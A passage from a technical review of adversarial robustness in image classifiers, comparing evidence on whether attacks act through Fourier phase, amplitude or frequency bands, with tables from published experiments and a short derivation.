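The first network had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training with ten steps of PGD. The third had the same adversarial training, but on images whose amplitude was a blend of their own and that of another image $x_0$, picked at random from the training set:

$$\hat{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\big[\lambda A(x_0) + (1-\lambda)A(x)\big]\,e^{i\varphi(x)}\right).$$

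Each training image kept its own phase exactly. The weight $\lambda$ was a random number between 0 and 1, so the image's amplitude ranged from almost unchanged to almost entirely that of the other image.

The ordinary network failed completely on the adversarial examples from all four attacks. It did better on the adversarial-amplitude images than on the adversarial-phase images, which agrees with Tan and colleagues. The four attacks include the gradient-free Square Attack, which suggests that this difference is not just a side effect of following gradients.

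Adversarial training improved accuracy on the adversarial examples and on both kinds of swapped image. The adversarially trained network did better on the adversarial-phase images than on the adversarial-amplitude images, whereas the ordinary network had done worse on the adversarial-phase images.

Blending the amplitudes during training further raised accuracy on the adversarial examples and the adversarial-phase images, but hardly changed it on the adversarial-amplitude images. Li and colleagues infer that the blended amplitudes forced the network to attend to phase patterns that attacks leave intact. They based their training method, DAT, on this idea.

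The last result is a little odd, because a network that has learned to rely less on amplitude should also suffer less when an attack changes the amplitude. Its accuracy on the adversarial-amplitude images should therefore have gone up too. Li and colleagues describe the unchanged accuracy as the network retaining its robustness to amplitude changes. It could also mean that accuracy on a swapped image is a poor guide to which component the network uses.

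### The size of the reversal

Xu and colleagues made the same comparison by restoring either the clean phase or the clean amplitude to adversarial examples. They tested an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. The table gives their accuracy in percent, so higher numbers now mean less damage.

| Classifier | Adversarial example | Clean phase restored (adversarial-amplitude image) | Clean amplitude restored (adversarial-phase image) |
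|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | 47.81 | 13.41 |
| Adversarial training | 46.82 | 69.00 | 70.10 |

For the ordinary classifier, restoring the phase helped by 34.4 points more than restoring the amplitude. For the adversarially trained one, restoring the amplitude helped by 1.1 points more. Xu and colleagues give no measure of variation for these figures, and a gap as small as the second could easily disappear or change sign with another training run. It is therefore safer to conclude that adversarial training removed the imbalance than that it reversed it, although Li and colleagues' results also suggest a reversal.

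Their defence offers some further evidence. Without changing the network, it adds learned patterns, which they call prompts, to the phase and amplitude of each test image. Each class has its own pair of prompts, and the defence uses the pair for the class that the network first predicts. To see how much each prompt mattered, Xu and colleagues gave one full weight and the other a weight of 0.01.

With the ordinary network, the phase prompts gave 34.44% accuracy against PGD and the amplitude prompts only 5.64%. With the adversarially trained network, the amplitude prompts did slightly better, at 50.87% compared with 47.69%, but their accuracy on clean images was much lower, at 73.84% compared with 84.31% for the phase prompts.

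A prompt can help without undoing specific damage, so this does not measure damage as a swap test does. Still, phase again has a large advantage in the ordinary network and loses it after adversarial training. In their final defence, Xu and colleagues adjust the weight of the amplitude prompts every five epochs (passes through the training data), based on the classifier's accuracy with each kind of prompt, rather than giving phase a fixed priority.

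### Why the answer depends on the classifier

If adversarial perturbations inherently damaged phase more than amplitude, the adversarial-phase images should be harder for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The budget and the Fourier transform are the same for both networks, but the perturbations differ because attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the network they target. The imbalance therefore depends on the combination of attack and model.

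Two linear classifiers applied to the earlier strip (4, 3, 2, 1) show how this can happen. Each scores the correct class with a weighted sum of the four samples. The first compares the left half of the strip with the right half, and the second compares the two ends with the middle. An attacker uses FGSM with a budget of 0.5 to lower each classifier's score.

| Weights | Perturbation | Fall in score, full attack | Fall in score, adversarial-phase strip | Fall in score, adversarial-amplitude strip |
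|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 2.0 | 1.79 | 0 |

Against the first classifier, the attack halves the slow wave's amplitude and leaves every phase unchanged, so the amplitude change does all the damage. Against the second, the attack produces the same perturbation as in the earlier example, which mainly shifts the slow wave's phase and slightly increases its amplitude. The phase change does nearly all the damage, lowering the score by 1.79 on its own, compared with 2.0 for the full attack. The amplitude change does no damage on its own, but it makes the phase-shifted wave more harmful.

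Both rows use the same image, attack and budget, yet a swap test would give opposite results. Real networks are not linear and their weights are not this simple, but the example shows that a result for one classifier need not hold for another.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that some phase patterns survive an attack and that adversarial training teaches the network to use them, so accuracy improves most on the adversarial-phase images. On this account, attacks on ordinary networks succeed mainly by damaging phase, and adversarial training works by repairing that weakness. This is consistent with all the swap results for ordinary networks.

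But the improvement could also come from the perturbations. An attack on an adversarially trained network follows different gradients and may put less of its effect into phase. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could test the adversarially trained network on perturbations computed against the ordinary one, and vice versa. If the order of the two swapped images depended on the network, that would support Li and colleagues' explanation. If it depended on the perturbations, the attack would have changed what it damages, and the adversarially trained network might be no better at using phase than the ordinary one.

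## The view that convolutional networks rely on amplitude

*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* agrees with the phase view that people recognise objects mostly by phase, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about networks. It argues that ordinary training leads a convolutional network to depend on amplitude, especially at high frequencies, and to neglect phase. Noise and other common corruptions easily disturb the amplitude spectrum, so the network fails on pictures that still look normal to people.

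The researchers use this dependence to explain two faults: errors on slightly altered pictures, and high confidence on pictures of things not in the training data. They infer that for some images a small change to the amplitude alone must be enough to change the label. This is also consistent with the phase view, since adversarial-amplitude images fooled ordinary networks more than a third of the time under PGD. The stronger claim, that networks mostly ignore phase, depends on the experiments.

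### Fused images

In the best-known example, the researchers combined the phase of a photograph of a revolver with the amplitude of a photograph of a jigsaw puzzle. People can still see the revolver, but a convolutional network labelled the image a jigsaw puzzle.

They found the same thing with pairs of CIFAR-10 images. The network labelled both originals correctly, and swapping their amplitudes also swapped the labels. They also tried pairs from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no correct label for a house number, but it still gave confident labels, which also followed the amplitude. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* similarly reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 labelled an image "frog" when it had the phase of a bird and the amplitude of a frog.

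These selected examples show that amplitude can override phase, but not how often it does. In 2022, Tan and colleagues took the revolver image as a sign that amplitude "generally" determines what convolutional networks predict. A year later, the same three researchers wrote only that predictions "sometimes" rely on amplitude, which fits the evidence better.

The jigsaw puzzle may also be a favourable choice because its pattern is fairly repetitive, and amplitude carries much of the structure of repetitive patterns even for people.

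### What training favours

*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* measured the contributions of phase and amplitude by training ResNet-18 on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images. The phase spectrum was either complete or limited to its low, middle or high frequencies, and so was the amplitude spectrum, which gave 16 combinations. Values removed by a filter were replaced with 1.

Accuracy was higher when the phase and amplitude came from the same band, so the networks learned from both. Removing parts of the amplitude spectrum changed accuracy over a wider range than removing parts of the phase spectrum. The researchers concluded that training relies more on amplitude than on phase.

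Removing the amplitude is the more severe of the two changes, though. In a 32 × 32 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an average of 0.5, the coefficient $X(0,0)$ is 512, and other low-frequency coefficients can also be large. Reducing such an amplitude to 1 almost removes the wave from the image, so its phase hardly matters either, whereas replacing a phase leaves the wave at full strength. The wider range could therefore come from losing both components at once.

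The ResNet-50 experiment in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* avoids this problem by keeping each image's phase and changing its amplitude. The table adds a fourth network, trained on both intact and swapped images. It also gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 common corruptions at five strengths. All figures are percentages.

| Training images | Clean images | Common corruptions | PGD |
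|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94.1 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Phase only, every amplitude set to one | 87.2 | 81.5 | 15.2 |
| Amplitude from another image | 92.7 | 86.5 | 0.2 |
| Intact and swapped together | 93.8 | 87.4 | 0.6 |

None of these networks withstands PGD. On common corruptions, the network trained on intact images loses 8.9 points from its clean accuracy, while the other three lose between 5.7 and 6.4. This gives some support to the idea that relying on amplitude makes a network fragile, but the effect is small. The phase-only network still has the lowest accuracy on corrupted images, because its clean accuracy is lower.

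A network can do without the correct amplitudes and lose only 1.4 points on clean images, so any reliance on amplitude must come from how training normally proceeds. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) offer an explanation in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*. They trained a small two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. During training, they tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first it did equally well on both sets, so it was using only amplitude. Later it did worse on the swapped set, which means it had begun to use phase.

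They argue that this is because amplitude is statistically simpler. If an image's statistics are the same at every position, its amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, while phase affects only relations among larger groups. In a simplified model with a flat amplitude spectrum, they proved that a single artificial neuron needs at least about $N^3$ examples to find a signal only in the phase, where $N$ is the number of pixels. For a 16 × 16 patch, $N^3$ is about 17 million.

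Natural images are easier because a few low-frequency waves are much stronger than the rest. Ricci and her colleagues conjecture that such a spectrum reduces the number of examples needed to little more than $N$, even if both classes have the same spectrum, so that amplitude cannot be used to tell them apart. In line with this, ResNet-18 took longer to start learning ten broad classes of photographs when every amplitude was equal than when every image had the average amplitude spectrum.

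A network may well learn from amplitude first, but these results suggest that it uses phase by the time it is fully trained.

### The augmentation

The remedy in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, usually shortened to APR, is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. It makes amplitude a poor guide to the label. The paired form, APR-P, works as follows:

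1. Take a batch of training images and pair each image $x_i$ with another image $x_j$ by shuffling the batch.
2. Compute the amplitude and phase spectra of both.
3. Combine the phase of $x_i$ with the amplitude of $x_j$ and apply the inverse DFT:
$$x_{\text{APR-P}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(A(x_j)\,e^{i\varphi(x_i)}\right).$$
4. Give the result the label of $x_i$, and train on it as well as on the original images.

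The single-image form, APR-S, makes two copies of an image and edits each at random, for example by rotating it, shearing it or reducing the number of brightness levels. It then combines the phase of one copy with the amplitude of the other. Both copies show the same object, so their amplitudes usually differ less than in APR-P. The edits come from AugMix, an earlier augmentation method, but the researchers left out changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because these might overlap with the test corruptions. APR-SP uses both APR-S and APR-P.

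### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

The researchers tested APR on CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class equivalent, CIFAR-100-C. The table gives the percentage of corrupted images that the networks mislabelled, averaged over four convolutional architectures. Mixup, another common augmentation, blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 | 55.6 |
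| Mixup | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| APR-P | 19.7 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 38.3 |
| APR-S | 12.2 | 36.8 |
| APR-SP | 10.0 | 33.9 |

APR-P is the cleanest test of the theory here because it changes only the amplitude. It removes about a third of the errors on CIFAR-10-C. APR-S does much better, but it also includes AugMix's edits, and AugMix does almost as well as APR-S without exchanging amplitudes.

*Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* reports a rerun that separates the effect of the edits from the rest of APR-S. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 86.0% with standard training, 88.5% with the edits alone and 90.0% with APR-S, so the edits account for 2.5 of the 4 points gained. APR-P reached 87.4%. APR-SP reached about 90% in both papers, but its gain over standard training was 19 points in the original and about 4 in the rerun, because the original's standard networks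 averaged only 71%. The two papers used different networks, and much of the apparent benefit depends on how weak the baseline is.

On ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* reports errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, an older network. APR-SP lowered the average for ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 65.0, compared with 68.4 for AugMix. The score fell from 75 to 49 for fog and from 79 to 57 for contrast. Glass blur and elastic distortion, which move parts of the picture, improved by only 6 and 8 points. Zoom blur, which overlays copies at different magnifications, did not improve. These results fit the theory fairly well, because APR trains a network to ignore changes in amplitude but does not prepare it for edges that have moved.

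The other test is whether a network is less confident, as it should be, about unfamiliar images, meaning those that belong to none of its classes. A standard score for this is the AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images rose from 88.1% to 93.1% with APR-P and to 94.7% with APR-SP. CSI, a method designed for this task, scored 94.0%.

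The improvement is only indirect evidence about ordinary networks, because training against a disturbance can help even if that disturbance was not the main cause of the original errors.

### Why adversarial phase can still fool the network more

In the swap tests, adversarial-phase images fooled ordinary networks more than adversarial-amplitude images did, by a wide margin under PGD. One might expect the opposite if these networks relied mainly on amplitude.

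Differences in architecture or training are an unlikely explanation. Both the bird with a frog's amplitude and the swap test come from *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, and both used ResNet-18 with ordinary training.

The size of the change is a better explanation. In a 32 × 32 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack that alters every pixel by 8/255 moves each Fourier coefficient by about 1 on average (as a root mean square). If the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, the coefficients apart from $X(0,0)$ have an average size of about 8. If the amplitudes of two photographs differ by half at every frequency, exchanging them moves the coefficients by about 4, four times as far as the attack does, and changes a typical pixel by about 32/255. A network's prediction could easily follow the amplitude in such an exchange and still be unaffected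 by the much smaller change in amplitude that an attack makes.

This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the phase part of an attack does more damage than the amplitude part. Separating reliance from sensitivity helps explain this. A classifier relies on a component if replacing it completely tends to change the label, and is sensitive to it if a small change has a large effect on the score.

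The two can point in opposite directions. Take the linear classifier with weights (1, 1, −1, −1), and let it label a strip "light on the left" when its score is positive and "light on the right" when its score is negative. The score depends only on the slow wave:

$$s = 1.41\,A\cos(\varphi + 45°).$$

For the strip (4, 3, 2, 1), the amplitude is 2.83, the phase is −45° and the score is 4. Changing the wave's amplitude changes the size of the score but never its sign, so the label relies entirely on phase. However, a small change in amplitude lowers this strip's score more than a phase change that moves the coefficient equally far. Turning the phase by 10° moves the coefficient by 0.49 and lowers the score only to 3.94, while reducing the amplitude by the same 0.49 lowers it to 3.30.

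A convolutional network's score might instead change steeply with phase but only within a narrow range, and slowly with amplitude over a wide range. Fused images would then get the label of the image that supplied the amplitude, while a small attack would be more effective if it changed the phase. The swap tests are compatible with this but don't establish it, because an adversarial-phase image may also keep more of the perturbation than an adversarial-amplitude image does.

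Convolutional networks may also rely on amplitude less than APR's account requires. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People did only slightly better than the networks in a test that gave all the images the same power spectrum and in another that added phase noise. Their lead was larger with blur, rotation and uniform noise. If the networks had relied mainly on amplitude, equalising the power spectrum should have hurt them far more than it hurt people.

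### Results on newer networks

Phase noise also considerably impairs more recent convolutional networks. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) scores networks on robustness to five kinds of distortion. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, scored 0.96 for noise, 0.74 for low-pass filtering and 0.56 for phase noise, its lowest result. The distortions are not matched in strength, so the ranking means little, but phase noise should have very little effect on a network that made little use of phase.

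Training affects these results as much as architecture does. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures and found that more training data improved accuracy more than a newer architecture did. The best vision transformer, trained on 14 million images, was more accurate than people on average.

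Their results for adversarially trained networks are hard to reconcile with APR's account. As adversarial training got stronger, these networks relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture, but they made more errors on randomly degraded images. Under APR's account, they should have made fewer errors, although shape and texture correspond only roughly to phase and amplitude.

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) uses the fused-image test, swapping components between 2,488 pairs of photographs from different classes in a set of 100. Two of the networks tested, GFNet and Yıldırım's own PRISM2D, do part of their processing in the Fourier domain. When he swapped the components of the photographs themselves, these networks gave the label of the phase source only about 14% of the time, far less often than one would expect from people. The other fused images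 got the label of either the amplitude source or some third class.

Yıldırım then made the swap on the features that the networks compute from the photograph. When the phases of one picture's features were combined with the amplitudes of another's, PRISM2D gave the label of the picture that supplied the phases about 76% of the time, and GFNet 72%. In ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, the figure was about 70% in an early layer and fell in later layers, where the network gradually loses information about position. These results show that early layers of a convolutional network carry a good deal of information about the object in the arrangement of their features. They don't show which part of the original spectrum the network used, because the phase of a feature map is not the phase of the photograph.

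The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the fused-image finding than *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* reported. Some newer networks still do not follow phase in swapped photographs the way people do, but GFNet and PRISM2D are not standard convolutional networks, and a network can fail to follow phase without relying on amplitude.

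## The view that frequency bands matter more than phase or amplitude

Other researchers divide the spectrum into frequency bands, rather than into phase and amplitude, and ask which bands an attack has to change. On this view, a classifier is vulnerable in the bands it depends on, and whether an attack alters the phases or the amplitudes there matters much less.

### High frequencies that people barely see

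Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented an influential early version of this idea in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split each CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency image, made from the coefficients within a distance $r$ of zero frequency, and a high-frequency image, made from the rest. With $r = 12$, the low-frequency image looks almost identical to the original, while a person can barely make out anything in the high-frequency image. They show eight test images for which ResNet-18 labelled the original and the high-frequency image correctly but mislabelled the low-frequency image.

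Proponents of this view argue that some high-frequency patterns correlate with the labels in a dataset. The network also learns these patterns because they lower the training loss, and an attacker can then change them without anyone noticing.

Wang and colleagues also derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a person sees a ship in both a photograph and its low-frequency version, but a network labels the photograph "ship" and the low-frequency version "truck". If the two versions differ by less than the attacker's budget, the low-frequency version is an adversarial example, so the network classifies the photograph correctly but not robustly. The argument is valid, but ordinary budgets are probably too small for it to apply. If a 32 × 32 image follows the $1/f$ rule and its pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, removing all frequencies beyond $r = 12$ changes a typical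 pixel by about 22/255, well over the usual budget of 8/255.

Eight selected images also can't show how much networks usually depend on high frequencies. In another experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of each image, then tested it on intact images. With $r = 12$, accuracy was 75.2% after training on low frequencies and 10.0%, no better than guessing, after training on high frequencies.

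Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found much more usable information at high frequencies. Their ImageNet networks reached 50% accuracy on images filtered so severely that the remaining detail was nearly invisible. The two results probably differ because of the test images. Yin's networks were trained and tested on filtered images, whereas Wang's were tested on intact images, which contained strong low-frequency waves that were absent from their training images.

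### Testing one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues also measured sensitivity at each frequency separately. They added a single wave to each test image,

$$x' = x + r\,v\,U_{u,v},$$

where $U_{u,v}$ is a wave of frequency $(u,v)$ scaled to have a Euclidean length of one, $v$ is its strength and $r$ is a random sign. Plotting the error rate for every frequency gives a "Fourier heat map" of the network.

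On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with random noise both made the network much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. This fits earlier evidence that adversarial training lowers accuracy on some common corruptions. For example, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe loss of contrast, which is a mostly low-frequency change.

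These waves are much larger than adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10 they had a length of 4 in each colour channel, which changes a typical pixel by about 32/255, four times the usual limit. The heat maps therefore show how a network responds to a strong wave that is not fitted to the image. The network could respond differently to a small change computed for that image.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues also shows the limits of describing a disturbance by its frequencies. They added "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption, to training images. The resulting network was more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but worse at handling fog. At the highest fog severity, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. Fog noise matches fog in the strength of each wave but not in how the waves line up with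 each other or with the picture, so this alignment must matter too.

### Perturbations that are not inherently high-frequency

Early evidence suggested that adversarial perturbations were mostly high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found this for a normally trained network, though adversarial training moved the perturbations towards low frequencies. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a similar result for universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images.

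*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that adversarial examples are neither high- nor low-frequency and that their spectrum depends on the dataset. It argues that researchers had generalised too far in assuming that perturbations people cannot see must be high-frequency. The early success of defences such as blurring and JPEG compression, which mainly remove fine detail, seemed to confirm this assumption. But there is no comparable test that removes low frequencies, because doing so also removes most of what determines the label. A fall in accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of which frequencies the perturbation occupied.

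*It Is All About Data*, however, cites a study in which convolutional networks tended to have smaller margins at low frequencies than at high ones. A margin is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes, so it usually took a smaller change to fool the network at low frequencies than at high ones.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* by taking the Fourier transform of the loss gradient. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

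The gradient is a natural choice because it also determines where a small attack puts its energy. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let $G$ and $\Delta$ be the DFTs of $g$ and of the perturbation $\delta$. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \sum_{h,w} g\,\delta \;=\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v} |G|\,|\Delta|\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between $G(u,v)$ and $\Delta(u,v)$ in the complex plane. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best small perturbation is a multiple of $g$, so its energy is greatest at the frequencies where $|G|$ is largest. FGSM keeps only the sign of $g$ at each pixel, which spreads some of the energy to other frequencies.

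### The sensitive-band hypothesis

This calculation covers a single small step. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed that white-box attacks in general similarly concentrate on whichever bands the target network is sensitive to. To test this, the researchers needed networks that used different bands of the same images.

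The experiments used three versions of ResNet-18 on each of three datasets. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one was trained only on low-pass filtered images. For CIFAR-10, the filter kept a central 16 × 16 square of the 32 × 32 spectrum. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for clean images filtered to two widths, unfiltered images, and images attacked with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

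| Training | 8 × 8 square kept | 16 × 16 square kept | Unfiltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.9 | 46.7 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Low-pass images | 45.3 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 57.8 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 51.7 |

The adversarially trained network and the network trained on low-pass filtered images both rely mainly on low frequencies. The adversarially trained network is robust, but training on low-pass filtered images gave almost no protection against PGD.

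Huang and colleagues averaged the spectra of PGD perturbations over the same 2,000 test images for three networks and found clear differences between them. Perturbations for the network trained on low-pass images fell mostly within the square of frequencies it had learned from, and those for the adversarially trained network were also mainly low-frequency. Training a network to use a different frequency band had only moved the attack to that band.

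They then filtered the perturbations themselves and added what was left to clean images. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth. The low-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs. Heat maps made with Yin's method showed that the ordinary Tiny ImageNet network was also much more sensitive to low-frequency waves, as the hypothesis predicts. The CIFAR-100 results fit the hypothesis less closely, since that network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies.

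The comparison between networks is the better evidence because the networks differ only in their training. The filtered perturbations are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues did not rescale them to equal strength. One may do more damage because the network is more sensitive to its frequencies or because it is stronger.

They also used their findings to design a defence that penalises differences between the Fourier transforms of the network's outputs for clean and adversarial images. It raised the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against AutoAttack from 48.2% to 50.0%. This improvement is not evidence about image bands, because frequencies in a list of class scores are unrelated to frequencies in an image.

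### Transformers and vision-language models

In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the filtering experiments to vision transformers. They applied the same low-pass filter to clean images and adversarial examples, then widened it step by step. When the filter kept only the lowest frequencies, four convolutional networks were about equally accurate on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. As the filter widened, accuracy on the adversarial examples rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on the clean images kept rising.

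Unlike the other models, the three vision transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial examples than on clean images when given only the low frequencies. This gap is the basis for the claim that attacks on transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies.

Chen and colleagues also combined the low frequencies of an adversarial example with the high frequencies of its clean original, and vice versa. The adversarial example's middle and high frequencies caused most of the drop in accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies did so for an adversarially trained one, which agrees with Huang and colleagues.

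Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively make convolutional networks less vulnerable. But a peak of 40% is a modest recovery, and these attacks were not designed to get past a filter. Given the results for the network trained on low-pass images, an attacker who knew about the filter would probably move the perturbation to the frequencies it lets through.

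In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers (embeddings) and labels an image by finding the text with the closest embedding. They filtered 1,000 ImageNet images more and more severely and compared each filtered image's embedding with its unfiltered one. The embeddings of clean images and images with random noise changed slowly. The embeddings of adversarial examples changed sharply as soon as the filter removed middle and high frequencies, even when the attack's budget was only 1/255. The misleading part of the embedding therefore depends heavily on those frequencies.

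An attack restricted to low frequencies could still succeed, but it needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible ripples in the image. Nie and colleagues based a defence on this difference. If filtering changes an image's embedding too much, the defence adjusts the image to move its embedding towards the filtered version's and away from the original's. Across 16 datasets, the defence beat the best previous one by an average of 18.1 points against a self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack.

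A month later, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found no such imbalance in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers written questions about images. They ran PGD at 8/255 on 400 multiple-choice questions, restricting the perturbation to a chosen band after every step. The attack succeeded 79.0% of the time with low frequencies, 82.3% with high frequencies and 81.3% with no restriction. With 400 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

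The two studies may be more compatible than they look. With a budget of 8/255, perturbing either band may be enough to change most answers, which would hide a difference in efficiency. Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks were particularly weak below 4/255, so repeating the test on Qwen3-VL with smaller budgets would test this. The studies also use different models and tasks, and they may define "low frequency" differently, since each research team chooses its own cut-off.

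Wani and colleagues also report that random noise changed about half of the model's answers, whichever frequency band the noise was in. This is surprisingly high, given that rotating the image changed only 12% of the same model's answers and shifting it changed 6%. The noise result needs replication before it counts as strong evidence that all bands matter equally.

### Reliance on a band and robustness

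If vulnerability depended mainly on frequency bands, training a network to use the right bands should make it robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this on networks that had become more robust by learning to match brain activity recorded from people looking at photographs. Networks matched to later stages of the brain's visual system were more robust than those matched to earlier stages.

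The researchers used the spectrum of successful PGD perturbations to estimate which bands each network relied on. More robust networks relied more on frequencies between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a range that earlier work had found critical for human object recognition. Reliance on this band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness, compared with 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for those between 56 and 112 cycles. These correlations alone might suggest that the choice of band explained the robustness.

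Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour the same bands, without using brain data. For 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised the phases outside the chosen band and kept every amplitude. The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks relied more on the intended band. But networks steered towards the 28–56 cycle band were less robust than ordinary ones, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, even though it shifted reliance much further than the brain data had. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness.

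Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Their experiment used one architecture, ResNet-18, and changed only the training images, so building a frequency preference into the architecture might work better. But their result is consistent with Huang's experiment, in which low-pass training failed. The band a network uses helps predict where an attack will put its energy, but is much less useful for predicting whether the attack will succeed.

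### Bands, phase and amplitude together

The filtering experiments cannot show whether phase or amplitude caused the damage within a band, because setting a coefficient to zero removes both. PGD restricted to a band can also change both. Some of the other measurements cover only amplitude. Nie and colleagues calculated how strongly CLIP's loss responds to the amplitude at each frequency, and Chen and colleagues compared the amplitude spectra of clean and adversarial images.

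The formula for the change in loss connects the two descriptions. The size of $G(u,v)$ determines how sensitive the network is at a given frequency, and its direction relative to the image's own coefficient $X(u,v)$ determines which component a small attack should change. The most effective small change is to the amplitude if $G(u,v)$ and $X(u,v)$ point in the same or opposite directions, and to the phase if they are at right angles.

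The two linear classifiers that gave opposite swap results on the strip (4, 3, 2, 1) both respond only to the slow wave, and both have $|G|$ = 2.83 at that frequency. An analysis by band would therefore find no difference between them.

Sensitivity to particular frequency bands and sensitivity to phase or amplitude can both be present, and in real images they are likely to overlap. High-frequency waves are usually weak, so the same perturbation changes them proportionally more, and a network that is sensitive to high frequencies could appear especially vulnerable to phase changes. Swapping only the phases or only the amplitudes within one band would help separate the two effects, as would attacks restricted to phase or amplitude alone.

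Shao and colleagues' training method gives some evidence that band and phase work together. Randomising the phases outside a band, without changing the amplitudes, made networks rely more on that band. Filtering the training images, which changes both phase and amplitude, shifted their reliance less precisely. A network's use of a band therefore seems to depend partly on whether the phases there are informative. The comparison is imperfect, however, because randomising the phases leaves strong, meaningless waves in the image that the network has to learn to ignore, while filtering weakens or removes them.

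## Whether phase is really changed more than amplitude

Li and colleagues' claim that attacks disproportionately affect phase combines two questions: how much an attack changes an image's phases compared with its amplitudes, and how strongly a classifier reacts to each change. Swap tests don't separate these questions.

The first question can be settled without a classifier. It needs some geometry and a fair way to compare an angle with a strength.

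### How a perturbation changes one wave

The DFT is linear, so adding a perturbation to an image adds the perturbation's Fourier coefficients to the image's. Let $X = A\,e^{i\varphi}$ be one coefficient of the clean image and $D$ the perturbation's coefficient at the same frequency. Both are arrows in the complex plane. Split $D$ into a part $a$ that points along $X$ and a part $b$ at right angles to it:

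$$X + D = (A + a + ib)\,e^{i\varphi}.$$

The new amplitude is $A' = \sqrt{(A+a)^2 + b^2}$, and the phase turns by the angle $\Delta\varphi$ of the complex number $(A+a) + ib$. If $D$ is much shorter than $X$, these simplify to

$$A' - A \approx a, \qquad \Delta\varphi \approx \frac{b}{A}.$$

So the part along $X$ changes the amplitude and the part at right angles changes the phase. Dividing $D$ by $X$ puts both changes on one scale:

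$$\frac{D}{X} = \frac{a + ib}{A} \approx \frac{A'-A}{A} + i\,\Delta\varphi.$$

The real part is the relative change in amplitude and the imaginary part is the phase change in radians. A 1% change in amplitude moves the coefficient as far as a phase change of 0.01 radians, or 0.57°.

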